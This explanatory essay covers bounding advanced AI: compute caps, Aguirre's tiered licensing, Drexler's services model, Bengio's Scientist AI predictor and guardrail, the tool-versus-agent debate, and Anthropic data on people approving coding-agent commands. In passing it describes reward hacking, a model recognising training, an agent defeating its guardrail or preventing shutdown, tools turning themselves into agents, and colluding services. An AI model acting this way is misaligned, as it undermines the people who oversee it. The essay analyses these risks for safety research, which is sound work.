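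The chips could help with enforcement. A chip could be built to connect only to chips on an approved list, or to stop working unless a regulator kept renewing its licence. A monitoring station could also check roughly where a chip is by sending it a message and timing the signed reply. If the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds of the message being sent, the chip must be within 1,500 kilometres, because no signal can make a longer round trip in that time without travelling faster than light. Aguirre would start with the United States and China and eventually hand the system to an international agency like the one that inspects nuclear facilities.

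The number of operations is only a proxy for ability, though, and companies have since learned to get more ability from each operation. Each main GPT model before GPT-5 had used about a hundred times the computing power of its predecessor. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that if GPT-5 had followed the trend, its first stage of training would have needed about 10²⁷ operations, exactly Aguirre's cap, but it used less computing power than its predecessor. An analyst at the research organisation Epoch AI estimated that a run of that size would take at least 200,000 of the roughly 500,000 chips that OpenAI had at the start of 2025. Researchers had also found cheaper ways to improve a model.

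On 4 December 2026 Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer of Anthropic, disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training, many of them far fewer. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* reports that he was responding to a proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, that companies agree on a limit for pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after its first stage of training. Kaplan objected that later reinforcement learning can make a model much more capable without changing its pretraining loss. He also gave figures for OpenAI's own models, with scores on a general index of ability that Anthropic uses internally.

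| Model | Pretraining loss | Ability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit on pretraining loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, even though o3 was more capable. It might also have encouraged companies to rely more on reinforcement learning, and Kaplan warned that badly designed rewards can teach a model to chase scores. Caputo (2025) had described a similar problem nearly two years earlier in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*. Governments were writing laws on the assumption that better AI would come from larger pretraining runs, just as companies were turning to models that do more of their computing when answering questions.

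Part of this criticism doesn't apply to Aguirre's cap, because he counts all the computation behind a model, including reinforcement learning, data preparation and the training of any larger model it learned from. By that count, some Claude models may have used more than Kaplan's figure suggests. Even so, most of them would have been well under a limit of 10²⁷ operations, though they were far more capable than anything that existed when Aguirre proposed it. A cap low enough to prohibit them might also have prohibited GPT-4, which used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations in 2023.

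Aguirre anticipated that gains in efficiency could weaken a cap on computation. In image recognition, the computation needed for a given level of performance has fallen by a factor of 2.5 a year. At that rate, a system that needs 10²⁷ operations today will need only 10²⁶ in two and a half years. Aguirre wrote that if general models improved as fast, a cap would not be useful for very long, and he wanted an international agency to be able to lower it. He meant the caps as a barrier to a runaway superintelligence and never claimed that they alone would prevent artificial general intelligence. They may still serve as that barrier if a runaway superintelligence takes vastly more computation than today's models, but nobody knows whether it does.

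Kaplan would replace the single limit with several measures. Companies would test models' abilities after training, check whether the models can evade monitoring, track how much AI is speeding up research, let outside auditors work on their premises, and wait before using a new model to develop the next one. These measures would reflect the danger more closely than a count of operations does, but they would again require people to examine and judge each system, which the count was supposed to avoid.

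### Aguirre's three properties

A tool can stay manageable without every bound. To decide which bounds matter, Aguirre starts by reading AGI as autonomy, generality and intelligence. A system is highly autonomous if it can carry out long tasks or complex real-world actions with little human oversight. It is highly general if it covers a wide range of tasks, including ones its developers did not train it for, and can learn new ones. It is highly intelligent if it matches human experts at what it does best or, for a general system, at a broad range of tasks.

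The danger is concentrated in systems that combine autonomy, generality and expert ability. A self-driving car is autonomous, but it can only drive. AlphaFold has expert ability but is neither autonomous nor general. GPT-4 was general, but it mostly acted only when instructed and was not an expert. A tool, in Aguirre's sense, should lack at least one of the three properties or come with a guarantee that people can control it. He would write this into law as a series of tiers.

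| The system is strong in | Requirement before training | Requirement before release |
|---|---|---|
| None of the three | None | None |
| One | None | Possibly a safety case, depending on its risks and use |
| Two | Registration | A safety case showing that the risk of major harm is below a set level, and independent audits |
| All three | Government approval of a safety plan | A safety case guaranteeing a limit on that risk, and an off switch nobody can remove |
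| Any of these, but above a computing cap | Forbidden until countries agree to raise the cap | Forbidden until countries agree to raise the cap |

A safety case is a documented argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for its use. Aguirre would also make companies liable for any harm from a system with all three properties, even if they had been careful. The law already treats people who handle explosives or keep wild animals this way. Companies could avoid this strict liability by showing that their system is weak, narrow or passive, which would give them a financial reason to build tools.

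The test is easy to apply to the charity's two systems but less comfortable to apply to recent models. Moonshot AI trained Kimi K3.1 Pro in hundreds of fields, and it scores 94.2% on an advanced science benchmark on which human experts average about 70%. Moonshot's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes an internal run in which the model worked through 167 separate missions to build a simulated human that could walk for 11.2 seconds. By Aguirre's definitions, the model is arguably strong in all three properties. Anyone has been able to download it since November 2026, and once other people have a model's weights, it can't have an off switch that nobody can remove.

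When a system acts for itself, Aguirre wants a guarantee on how far it can go, by which he means a probability that something will happen and a reason to believe that number. Engineers already do this when they publish a part's average time between failures. If the ranking program runs on a computer with no network connection, the charity might put the chance of it sending an order this year at one in 100,000, based on how often somebody plugs in a cable by mistake. A supplier who promises that the agent will never run an unapproved trial, because its instructions forbid it, has not given a probability. If the supplier adds that the agent obeyed in all of 10,000 tests, the staff can work one out, but they should believe it only if their own work resembles the tests. Aguirre hopes that formal verification will eventually provide stronger reasons to believe such numbers.

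Aguirre acknowledges that his test has a weakness, because greatly increasing any one of the three properties tends to increase the others. A system that is very general and very able can write a plan for almost anything, and a few lines of software that feed each step of the plan back to it will turn it into an agent, which gives it the third property. He suggests deliberately weakening the system's ability to plan, or building an oracle that avoids questions about what to do, but either would make the system less useful to the people most likely to pay for it.

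His law allows for this by treating a system as autonomous if somebody could easily make it autonomous. Under a strict reading of that rule, few of today's strongest models would count as passive.

### Many services in place of one agent

People might get general abilities without building any one system that has them. In Drexler's model, Comprehensive AI Services, thousands of systems each provide a service, such as translating, designing a part or checking a design. Together they could eventually do anything a superintelligent agent could. One service would be developing new services, so the collection could keep expanding and improving. People would guide it towards particular goals using programs that predict what they would approve of.

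Drexler was partly describing how AI progresses. Good's ultraintelligent machine redesigns itself, but developers improve AI through research, which they can automate one task at a time without building a single system that does all of it. By the time anyone could build a self-improving agent, people could already get most of what it offered from very capable AI services, so Drexler concluded that such agents "offer no compelling value". Companies have since put enormous effort into building agents, which suggests that customers see value in handing over a whole job instead of assembling services for it.

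The charity could divide its agent's work among four programs. One would search the literature, another would propose proteins, the ranking program would score compounds, and the last would draft the order forms. A chemist would read each result before passing it on. None of the programs would have all three of Aguirre's properties. Aguirre favours this kind of composite system and accepts that some parts may be opaque, as long as none comes close to general intelligence and people can follow how the parts work together.

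People may understand every part of a system without being able to follow the whole. Suppose the charity has a forecasting program that predicts next week's demand for a compound by adding 10% to this week's orders, and a purchasing program that orders the forecast amount plus another 10% to be safe. Each rule is simple. But the purchasing program's orders feed into the next forecast, so the order grows by 21% a week, from 100 vials to more than 4,500 after twenty weeks.

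Someone who looked at both programs together would spot this easily. Spotting such effects gets harder as the number of services grows, because twenty services have 190 possible pairs, and some effects involve three or more services. Reliability also falls. If twenty services work in sequence and each is right 97% of the time, the final result is right only about 54% of the time. The twelve harmless laboratory requests that add up to a forbidden trial could also come from twelve separate services.

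A collection of services can also become an agent. If the chemist writes a script to pass results between the services, the charity will have a system that chooses targets, picks compounds and orders tests without her. Every part is still narrow, but the whole is now autonomous and much more general. Somebody therefore has to apply Aguirre's test to the assembled system, and again whenever the connections change.

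Drexler recognised several of these risks. He writes in his report that the conditions for avoiding agent-like behaviour need further study, and that services could help people build dangerous agents. He is more confident that services set to check one another can be kept from colluding, because he considers collusion fragile and easy to disrupt. A composite system does have an advantage over a single agent, because its parts communicate through channels that people can record, restrict or cut, whereas nobody can have a chemist check the work between two steps inside a neural network. The charity keeps that advantage only while the messages stay readable and somebody has time to read them.

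### Misuse and opacity

Bounds help a tool's operators control it, but they don't help other people control the operators. In 2022 Fabio Urbina and colleagues at a small drug company took a program that searched for medicines while avoiding toxic molecules, and changed it to search for toxic ones. In less than six hours it proposed 40,000, including the nerve agent VX. The program was narrow and took no actions of its own, like the charity's ranking program, and it did exactly what its users told it to.

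Aguirre describes the general problem as high ability combined with high loyalty. Somebody who wants a chemical weapon today has to find a team of chemists and persuade them to do something plainly illegal, but a loyal tool would not need persuading. He would therefore restrict which powerful systems companies can release for anyone to modify, and would put an expert system for virology in a stricter tier even if it were narrow and passive. The computing caps would not help here, because narrow systems can need very little computing. AlphaFold used only about a hundred-thousandth of the operations that GPT-4 did. Hackers are already using general models for illegal purposes. Ding and Anderson cite research by the security company CrowdStrike which found that hackers had used DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries.

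A bounded tool may also be completely opaque. Drexler expects neural networks to remain hard to understand internally, but argues that people can still control what they do by restricting the information and resources that go in and out of them. This argument is reasonable for the ranking program, whose predictions the laboratory can test, but less so for a tool whose results nobody can check. COMPAS, the secret risk score, lacked all three of Aguirre's properties, yet judges could consult it and a defendant could not find out why his score was high.

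## A predictor without goals: the Scientist AI proposal

Most bounds that developers use today make a system less able. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who won the Turing Award in 2018, wants to remove a system's goals instead, without limiting its understanding. His proposed Scientist AI would learn as much as possible about the world and answer questions with probabilities, without any preference about what people did next. If it worked, the medical charity could use a system that knew as much about motor neurone disease as a superintelligence but behaved like the ranking program.

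Bengio and twelve co-authors set out the Scientist AI plan in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). One use they proposed was research on how to build smarter AI safely, which they consider particularly dangerous to give to agents. Bengio also founded LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal, to develop the system.

### Three components of agency

*The Scientist AI*, LawZero's non-technical overview by Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, divides agency into affordances, goal-directedness and intelligence. Affordances are the actions open to a system. A weighing scale can only display a weight, but a language model with internet access can send emails. Goal-directedness means having preferences about how things turn out, and intelligence covers learning and reasoning. LawZero would restrict affordances, remove as much goal-directedness as possible and put no limit on intelligence.

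A goal-directed system prefers one outcome to another when all else is equal. A program that sorts X-rays and is trained only to fit past records has no such preference, but it gains one if its makers count mistakes about one disease twice as heavily.

In a comment on the 2025 paper, Raymond D objects that this depends on how one describes the system. He says he could train a program only to classify chess moves by quality, and it would become a chess player as soon as somebody labelled its outputs "moves". The objection is sound, and it limits what LawZero can promise, because a user could still supply a goal even if careful training prevented goals from arising inside the network.

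### Separating claims from facts

Bengio thinks current language models pick up goals nobody chose, both from imitating text that people wrote for their own purposes and from training for human approval. LawZero would use much the same text but turn most statements into communication acts, such as "a company claimed in May that compound 12 slows the disease". It would reserve the plain form, "compound 12 slows the disease", for measurements, mathematical proofs, the outputs of programs, and hypotheses whose truth the system has to estimate.

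When the system learns from a claim, a component called the explainer proposes reasons somebody made it. One of these must be that the claim is true, so the system has to estimate how likely that is. Suppose it starts by giving compound 12 a 50% chance of working. If the company would announce success 90% of the time when the compound works and 80% of the time when it doesn't, the announcement raises the chance only to 53%. A positive laboratory test would raise it to 90% if the test comes out positive for 90% of working compounds and 10% of useless ones. A thousand copies of the announcement would add almost nothing, because people could have copied it whether or not it was true.

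The verified facts would come mainly from mathematics, computing and science. In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, recorded in April 2026, Bengio said that these facts mainly serve to teach the system the difference between the two forms, so that people can later use the factual form to ask about anything. His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, asked whether a distinction learned from mathematics would carry over to psychology. Bengio replied that if it didn't, the system would give less confident answers, with probabilities far from 0 and 1.

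That would be a fairly harmless failure. But the system could also learn, with full confidence, that "true" in medicine means "what a textbook would say". LawZero's main technical paper assumes that the system learns the correct meaning, but treats this assumption as one that needs testing. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) suggest comparing the system's answers to both forms of a statement, and to paraphrases and translations of it.

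### Probabilities and a guardrail

The central component is the predictor. Given a statement y and some context x, it returns Q(y | x), its estimate of the probability that y is true. Training pushes this estimate towards

P(y | x, D)

where D is the fixed set of training data and P starts from a broad set of beliefs that favours simple explanations. Bengio and colleagues call a predictor honest if its answers depend only on those starting beliefs, the data and the design of the model, and never on what the answers will bring about. An honest predictor can still be wrong.

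For a hard question, the explainer proposes several chains of intermediate statements. The predictor rates the statements and averages over the chains. The explainer may produce creative or even misleading statements, as long as the predictor that rates them stays neutral. Fornasiere and colleagues compare this to checking a powerful prover with a weaker but trusted verifier.

Before releasing an answer, ordinary software asks the predictor how likely some specified harm is if people receive the answer and if they don't. This is the guardrail, which withholds the answer when

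log-odds of harm if released − log-odds of harm if withheld ≥ α

If releasing an answer would raise the chance of harm from one in a thousand to one in a hundred, the natural log of that probability would rise by about 2.3, so a guardrail with α set at 1 would withhold the answer. People choose α and define the harm. The rule assumes that withholding an answer is safe, which suits a question about nerve gas better than one from a doctor whose patient is getting worse.

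The guardrail is separate software, but it uses the same predictor to judge answers. One error in that predictor could therefore produce both a dangerous answer and a report that the answer is harmless.

### A forecast that causes a shortage

LawZero's most important training rule, consequence invariance, is that nothing in training may reward, penalise or select a predictor because of what happens when people use its answers. The predictor can still learn to forecast those effects, and it needs to, because some forecasts change the outcomes they predict.

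Suppose pharmacies ask how likely a drug is to run out this month. If the published forecast is below 50%, nobody hoards the drug and the chance of a shortage is 10%. If the forecast is 50% or more, people hoard it and the chance is 99%. Forecasts of 10% and 99% would therefore both be accurate.

A developer might publish the forecasts, wait a month and reward the predictor for accuracy. A common measure of error is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where a shortage counts as 1 and no shortage as 0. For an accurate forecast p, this averages p(1 − p), which is 0.09 for the 10% forecast and about 0.01 for the 99% forecast. Although every forecast would be accurate and nobody would have asked for a shortage, training would favour the predictor that causes one, because its error is about one-ninth as large.

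Under LawZero's rule, the predictor instead learns to answer "how likely is a shortage if we publish 10%?" and, separately, "how likely is it if we publish 99%?" Each question has one correct answer given the past data. Training ignores what happens after publication, so the predictor gains nothing from a shortage. The choice moves to the scaffold, the software around the predictor, which looks for a forecast q that satisfies

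q = Q(shortage | we publish q)

Both 10% and 99% do. The scaffold must choose between them by a written rule that people can inspect. If the rule is to choose the less harmful result, for example, the scaffold would publish 10%.

Sometimes no forecast satisfies the equation. If a warning made pharmacies ration the drug, the chance of a shortage might be 80% after a forecast below 50% and 20% after a higher one. The closest forecast would be 50%, which is off by 30 points. The scaffold could publish that forecast or publish nothing.

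All this depends on the predictor answering the what-if questions correctly, which Fornasiere and colleagues call an open problem. Past data contain little about how people react to a forecaster they trust more than any human. Bengio and colleagues suggest staging small forecasts of this kind and adding the results to the training data.

They also define the rule mathematically. Let σ be any rearrangement of possible futures that leaves the past and the starting probabilities unchanged. Training is consequence-invariant if its measure of error, J, satisfies J(Q) = J(σQ) for every predictor Q, and if a training step from σQ to σQ′ is always as likely as one from Q to Q′. For example, if a shortage is equally likely in two towns, and swapping them changes nothing else, training cannot favour a predictor that pushes the shortage into one town over a predictor that pushes it into the other.

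The symmetry gives more protection against some kinds of steering than others. Bengio and colleagues describe a point that moves left or right along a line, partly in response to forecasts. An invariant predictor cannot steer the point to +5 from both sides, since it would have to pull equally hard towards −5. It could steer the point to 0, because 0 is its own mirror image.

### Harm that needs thousands of matching errors

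No trained predictor will match its target exactly, so training might accidentally produce one whose errors allow a catastrophe. Bengio and colleagues argue that this is very unlikely, because serious harm usually requires many coordinated errors. In their example, a predictor acts as a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. To severely harm 100 healthy users, the chatbot might need to give each of them 100 harmful replies, and the predictor would have to misjudge all 10,000 as safe.

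Their theorem groups predictors into bands with about the same training error. It counts a predictor as dangerous if using it behind the guardrail raises the log-odds of the specified harm by more than a chosen limit, compared with never answering at all. At every step of training,

probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training, when the networks' settings are random. C is the most that training can multiply the share in any band. After training, the dangerous share within each band is therefore at most C × R. The probability that the trained predictor is dangerous is an average of these shares, so it is also at most C × R. If R were one in a trillion and C were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a billion.

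The theorem is useful only if C and R are small. Consequence invariance is the reason to expect a small C, because if the effects of answers never influence training, it could favour dangerous predictors only by coincidence. R should also be small because so many errors are required. If one predictor in a hundred made any given error about the chatbot, and the errors were independent, the share making all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

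Bengio and colleagues offer that figure only as an illustration, and the theorem doesn't assume that errors are independent. The true share could be much larger, because a neural network's errors often have a common cause. A predictor that had wrongly learned that flattery is harmless might make all 10,000 errors at once, and one predictor in a hundred might have learned that. Bengio and colleagues reply that training would penalise a distorted concept because it would clash with paraphrases, implications and other evidence. This is a good reason to expect fewer such predictors, but it doesn't establish how many would remain.

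Bengio told 80,000 Hours that the guarantee covers any harm a randomly initialised network could not cause except by incredible luck. This is weaker than it sounds, because the theorem doesn't compare a trained predictor with typical random networks, which can do almost nothing. It compares the predictor with random networks in the same error band, which for a good predictor are the extremely rare ones that predict just as well by chance. Nobody can collect a sample of those and count the dangerous ones. Bengio and colleagues accept that neither C nor R can be calculated directly in practice, and propose searching for dangerous predictors within a band. Finding many would refute the claim that R is small, but finding none would not prove it.

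Even with a perfect predictor, the wider safety argument also needs the guardrail to be adequate over a long series of answers. Suppose α is 0.01, and the predictor gives 1,000 answers that each raise the log-odds of harm by just under 0.01. If the effects add up, the odds of harm grow by a factor of about 22,000, and a one-in-a-million risk becomes about 2%. Developers could cap the total risk over a fixed period, but they would have to show how the effects of separate answers combine.

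The argument covers hidden goals in the predictor, but according to LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), it does not by itself cover deliberate misuse, isolated honest mistakes or larger agents built on the predictor. Bengio now thinks a small group using AI to seize power may be more likely than an accidental loss of control, partly because he believes he has found a way to prevent such a loss.

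LawZero also concludes that there is no trade-off between accuracy and safety. That is plausible for deception, since a more accurate predictor can make fewer coordinated errors. It doesn't hold for misuse, because an accurate answer about nerve agents is more dangerous than a wrong one.

### What it would take to build

There are no results for a Scientist AI at frontier scale, and LawZero has not reported training one of any size. The only experimental paper on LawZero's *Research* page in November 2026 was about existing language models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. The researchers disturbed a model's internal activity while it read one sentence, then asked it which sentence they had disturbed. All the models could identify the sentence, often with perfect accuracy. Since developers sometimes use one of these disturbances in training, a model might be able to recognise that it is being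 trained. That would make ordinary safety tests less trustworthy, but it is not evidence that LawZero's alternative works or fails.

LawZero plans to train a small model from scratch, probably with fewer than 10 billion parameters, and compare it with an ordinary model of the same size trained on the same data. It also plans to retrain existing models with its method. Retraining is much cheaper, but the mathematical guarantee no longer applies because it requires training to start from random weights. Bengio said the team had already found that most open models score worse on standard tests after any retraining, probably because their makers had tuned them to those tests. That makes it hard to tell whether the new method reduces capability.

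The conditions are demanding even for a small model. Bengio and colleagues specify what the software that separates claims from facts must achieve, but they haven't supplied a finished method. They also accept that consequence invariance would be hard to confirm by watching a predictor's answers. The rule applies to how developers choose between versions as well as how they train each one. A company that kept whichever version led more customers to renew their subscriptions would break this rule, because it would be selecting a predictor for its effects on people.

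LawZero had raised about $35 million from donors by April 2026 and was negotiating with governments for more, but a full-scale model would cost billions. Using the predictor only as a guardrail for another company's agent would roughly double the computing bill if the two were equally capable. Bengio thinks a guardrail that specialises in predicting harm could be smaller. But he accepts that a more intelligent agent could outwit a weaker guardrail, so saving money this way may bring back the capability gap between them.

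According to Wiblin's summary, critics doubt that the method would be so sound in practice and fear that it will arrive too late to matter. Bengio's answer is to start with a guardrail that lacks the full guarantee and use the time this gains to build something better. He told Fortune (2026) that he was increasingly confident of a technical solution within "a reasonable number of years", but admitted that few people who work on catastrophic AI risks agree.

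### Theories that people cannot follow

A reliable probability is useful even if nobody understands the theory behind it. The charity's staff can check the predictor's track record by seeing whether about 900 of every 1,000 statements it rates at 90% turn out to be true. This check works much better for laboratory results than for claims about the next thirty years.

The explainer has to give its reasons in ordinary language as well as a number. A chemist could ask about any step separately, and Fornasiere and colleagues expect this to make goals harder to hide. But an argument of 5,000 clear statements is too long for her to hold in mind, and a new theory may need concepts that no human word describes. The system learns what factual statements mean largely from how people use words, so the meaning of its most original ideas would be the least well established. Bengio and colleagues want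 it to be uncertain in such cases, which is safer but gives up some of the knowledge the design was meant to keep.

The network may also contain beliefs that it never puts into words. Getting a system to report what it believes, rather than what a person would say in its place, is known as the problem of eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). In his November 2025 talk, *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio argued that a Scientist AI might withhold knowledge but would not lie. Bengio and colleagues concede that their design only partly solves the problem, but they argue that a full solution is unnecessary because hidden beliefs could cause serious harm only through a coordinated pattern of wrong answers. This argument again depends on C and R being small.

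### Asking for the best plan

A system that only reads may struggle to do science, because existing data often fit more than one causal explanation. If one theory gives a compound a 90% chance of working, another gives it 10%, and the data support both equally, the Scientist AI will answer 50%. Fornasiere and colleagues say it would have no drive to find out which theory is right. Wiblin raised this concern with Bengio, who replied that a good predictor can also estimate how much people would learn from each possible experiment. People, or an agent built on the predictor, could then choose an informative experiment that is unlikely to hurt anyone.

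The same method can choose anything else. The charity could write a program that generates 10,000 plans, uses the predictor to estimate each one's probability of producing a cure by 2035, and carries out the plan with the highest probability. The predictor still has no goals, but together with the program it forms an agent that chooses actions to reach one. Fornasiere and colleagues would stop public users from asking how agents behave, for example what an expert chemist would do to make LSD. A question about a plan's results might pass that filter, and the guardrail itself relies on the predictor's answers to such questions.

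LawZero accepts this. Bengio and colleagues state that their guarantees do not prevent anyone from using the predictor in an agent, and Bengio now presents that possibility as an advantage because customers want agents. He plans to build one by asking the predictor which actions are likely to achieve both a user's goal and a safety goal. People could at least read and change such an agent's written goals. But the charity could still write the wrong goal, and the plan most likely to produce a cure might involve preventing anyone from stopping it.

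Searching through plans also makes the guardrail's mistakes more dangerous. If the guardrail wrongly passes one harmful plan in 1,000, and the program considers 10,000 harmful plans, about ten will get through. If harmful shortcuts make a cure more likely, the program will probably pick one of those ten. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that no imperfect guardrail could withstand an agent trained to defeat it. He therefore proposes training the agent and the guardrail as one network and keeping the agent from exploiting questions on which the guardrail is uncertain. This should help when the guardrail reports uncertainty, but not when it is confidently wrong. The 2026 theorem does not cover such agents, and LawZero is still working on them.

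## Why bounded tools tend to become agents

LawZero's predictor would have no goals, but a short program that asked it for the best plan and carried that plan out would be an agent with goals. Bengio expects customers to want such agents. Karnofsky and Yudkowsky argued publicly in 2012 about whether people would leave a very capable tool as a tool, and the question is still disputed. Others have since added reasons to expect tools to become agents, and there are now figures on how much people delegate to AI.

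### The exchange of 2012

Karnofsky thought that a tool "ought to be our default picture" of advanced AI, because nearly all the software he knew of already worked that way. IBM's Watson had answered questions by itself on the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, but it could just as easily display its top candidate answers with a score for each. He also suspected, without much confidence, that intelligence involves listing possible actions and scoring them before taking any. If so, programmers could keep the scoring and leave out the instruction to act.

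Some people had told Karnofsky that developers would build agents anyway, to gain power before other teams did. He replied that a programmer who did this would be ignoring conventional wisdom about safety out of greed, and that the answer was security measures to stop people from launching unsafe agents. He had a reckless programmer in mind and did not consider a careful company that drops an approval step because its customers find it tedious.

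Even Karnofsky, the best-known advocate of tools, expected people to delegate more to a tool with a good record. At first, people would review all its proposals for collecting data, but they could stop reviewing particular steps once these had clearly worked as intended. He later sketched a similar procedure for a whole system, which prints a plan and answers questions about its effects. People adjust the program until the plan looks safe, then carry out the plan by other means. After enough good plans, he wrote, "more automation may be called for".

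*Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (Yudkowsky, 2012) argues that "just make suggestions" is an English phrase, not a design. Karnofsky had outlined a program that scores every possible action and reports the best one, but no program can do that for a hard problem. Counting the moves in a given solution to a Rubik's Cube is easy, but researchers took about thirty years to establish that some positions need 20 moves and none needs more. They still cannot compute the shortest solution for every position. A planner for the real world would have to search selectively, so its advice would depend partly on which plans it examined.

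Explaining the plan is also hard. If you ask Deep Blue why you should move a pawn, the full answer is a tree of billions of positions. If a planner prints a DNA sequence and predicts that the resulting protein will cure cancer, people cannot work out for themselves that the protein will fold as predicted. Yudkowsky expected the designers to tire of taking answers on faith and to add a requirement that plans be understandable.

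He used a reader's example to show how that could go wrong. A patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease, and the program, which scores its reports on accuracy, answers that death is near and unavoidable. The patient despairs and commits suicide, which makes the report accurate and ends the disease at no cost. LawZero's rule against training on the effects of answers is meant to prevent this kind of self-fulfilling forecast.

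Yudkowsky also denied that developers naturally build tools. People notice the software that shows them things, but most code runs without their input. A computer moves data around its memory without a user's approval, a car adjusts its own fuel mix, and trading programs place orders in microseconds. Human advice in these cases isn't worth the trouble of getting it. He pointed out that McCarthy, Minsky, Good and Vinge had all thought about advanced AI without settling on tools as the solution. He was arguing only that the idea was less obvious than Karnofsky supposed, and the point is not evidence against tools.

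The objection about design has held up only in part. Yudkowsky assumed that somebody would have to state the user's wishes in mathematics, but language models have learned a good deal from human text about what people mean. In 2023, readers discussing *Can we evaluate the “tool versus agent” AGI prediction?* recalled a story about a machine that is told to fill a cauldron and floods the room to be surer of success. They noted that ChatGPT usually interprets requests more sensibly. One reader warned that a model trained to imitate people could learn deception from the same human text.

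The difficulty of checking answers remains, though less for proteins, which a laboratory can test, than for most plans.

### Gwern's two arguments

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the writer Gwern argues that agents will beat tools on both speed and intelligence.

The argument about speed uses Amdahl's law, a rule from computing about how far one slow step limits a whole process. If a person's approval takes a share h of the total time, and a machine does the rest s times faster than before, the whole process speeds up by

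1 / (h + (1 − h)/s)

However large s becomes, this never exceeds 1/h. In Gwern's example, a person accounts for half the delay in a trading firm's decisions, so better software can at most double the speed of those decisions.

The incentive to remove the person also grows as the software improves, even though the person's approval may be just as useful as before. Suppose a job takes nine hours of work and one hour of approval. Skipping the approval saves a tenth of the time. If a program does the work nine times as fast, skipping the approval saves half the time. If it does the work ninety times as fast, skipping the approval cuts the whole job from 66 minutes to six.

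Sometimes the person also makes the results worse. In "advanced chess", where people play with the help of programs, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the software to catch blunders. Later, players mostly picked among the programs' suggestions. By around 2007, according to Gwern, human mistakes, including clicks on the wrong square, increasingly decided games. People now contribute mainly by preparing openings.

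Chess and trading are the best cases for this argument, because results come quickly and a slower competitor loses at once. When a charity spends ten days reviewing a compound, the delay matters to patients, but the charity doesn't lose the cure to a rival.

Gwern's other argument is that a system learns more if it can choose its own data and computations. His proof, which he calls trivial, is that an agent can always decline to act and so do as well as a tool, and it does better when acting helps. The proof assumes that the agent has enough experience to learn when to hold back. It also compares only performance, so an agent that scores slightly higher but occasionally does something disastrous still counts as the better system.

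The gain from choosing data can be very large. Suppose the charity's chemists want the lowest of 1,000 doses that kills a cell culture, and they know the highest one does. If they have to pick all their tests in advance, they may need 999. If each result decides the next dose, they can start in the middle, halve the remaining range with each test, and finish in ten.

But a chemist could approve each of those ten tests. The feedback saves the work, and the program can get it without being allowed to order tests itself. Many of the other actions that Gwern lists, such as concentrating on one part of an image or deciding how long to calculate, happen entirely inside the computer, and a bounded tool can do all of these. So the argument about intelligence is a good reason to let systems choose what to look at, but only the argument about speed explains why needing the chemist's approval is a problem.

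Gwern also uses Karnofsky's own example against him. Google Maps only displays routes, but so many drivers follow them that the directions change the traffic. Critics in Los Angeles and elsewhere accuse navigation apps of making traffic worse. Although each driver can ignore the directions, the app and its users together behave rather like a system that sends cars around a city.

### The tool as its own best plan

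*Tools want to become agents* (Armstrong, 2014) gives a reason for tools to become agents that doesn't depend on competition. Armstrong imagines an owner asking a tool for the best plan to reach some goal with the owner's resources. Those resources include the tool itself, which may be the most capable of them. For almost any goal, the best plan may therefore be to turn the tool into an agent with that goal, and this plan gets better as the tool gets smarter.

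The plan does not have to be so explicit. It could be a complicated scheme that has this effect along the way, or one that copies the tool's software into another system. It could also lead people to consult the tool often and always follow its recommendations.

If the charity asked a planning program for the fastest route to a treatment, the program might recommend connecting itself to the laboratory's ordering system. It could do so without any hidden motive, since a human consultant who saw staff copying orders from one screen to another would probably recommend the same.

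A reader objected that a tool with a finite task would finish it and stop. Armstrong answered that a tool told to "suggest a plan and stop" could still suggest a plan that creates an agent. He is right about a planner that can choose any plan, but the charity's ranking program can't suggest one because it only prints lists of compounds. In the same discussion, Armstrong conceded that it would take much more work to show how far his simple case extends to real systems.

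In his argument, the owner can also refuse the plan, at least if it accurately describes what it would do. Another reader worried that people would give a tool more freedom in small steps, each of which seemed sensible at the time. This has turned out to be the more practical concern, since developers connected language models to the internet without a tool suggesting it.

### How people approve what agents do

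People can also turn a tool into an agent without changing the software, by approving whatever it proposes. Gwern expected users to check a tool's answers less as they came to trust it. Programming is the best place to test this, because coding agents often ask permission before they run a command or change a file.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined use of Claude Code, the company's coding agent. People who had used it for fewer than 50 sessions let it run with full automatic approval about 20% of the time. By 750 sessions, this rose to more than 40%. The longest uninterrupted stretches of work, at the 99.9th percentile, grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. The median stretch lasted about 45 seconds.

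Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic takes this as a sign that they were still overseeing the agent, but by watching and stepping in instead of approving every step. That is plausible, but these users were mostly trying to get the job done. Their most common reason for interrupting was to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), followed by the agent being slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Someone who steps in because the agent has misunderstood a request won't necessarily notice that it is about to copy a password.

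Anthropic later measured this more directly in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Its research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for what looked like an ordinary coding study. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests.

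An automated classifier, a model that judges each action before it runs, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. It blocked 800 that the testers approved, while the testers blocked 6 that it allowed. Requiring both to approve every command would have stopped 943, or 89.6%, about half a percentage point more than the classifier alone.

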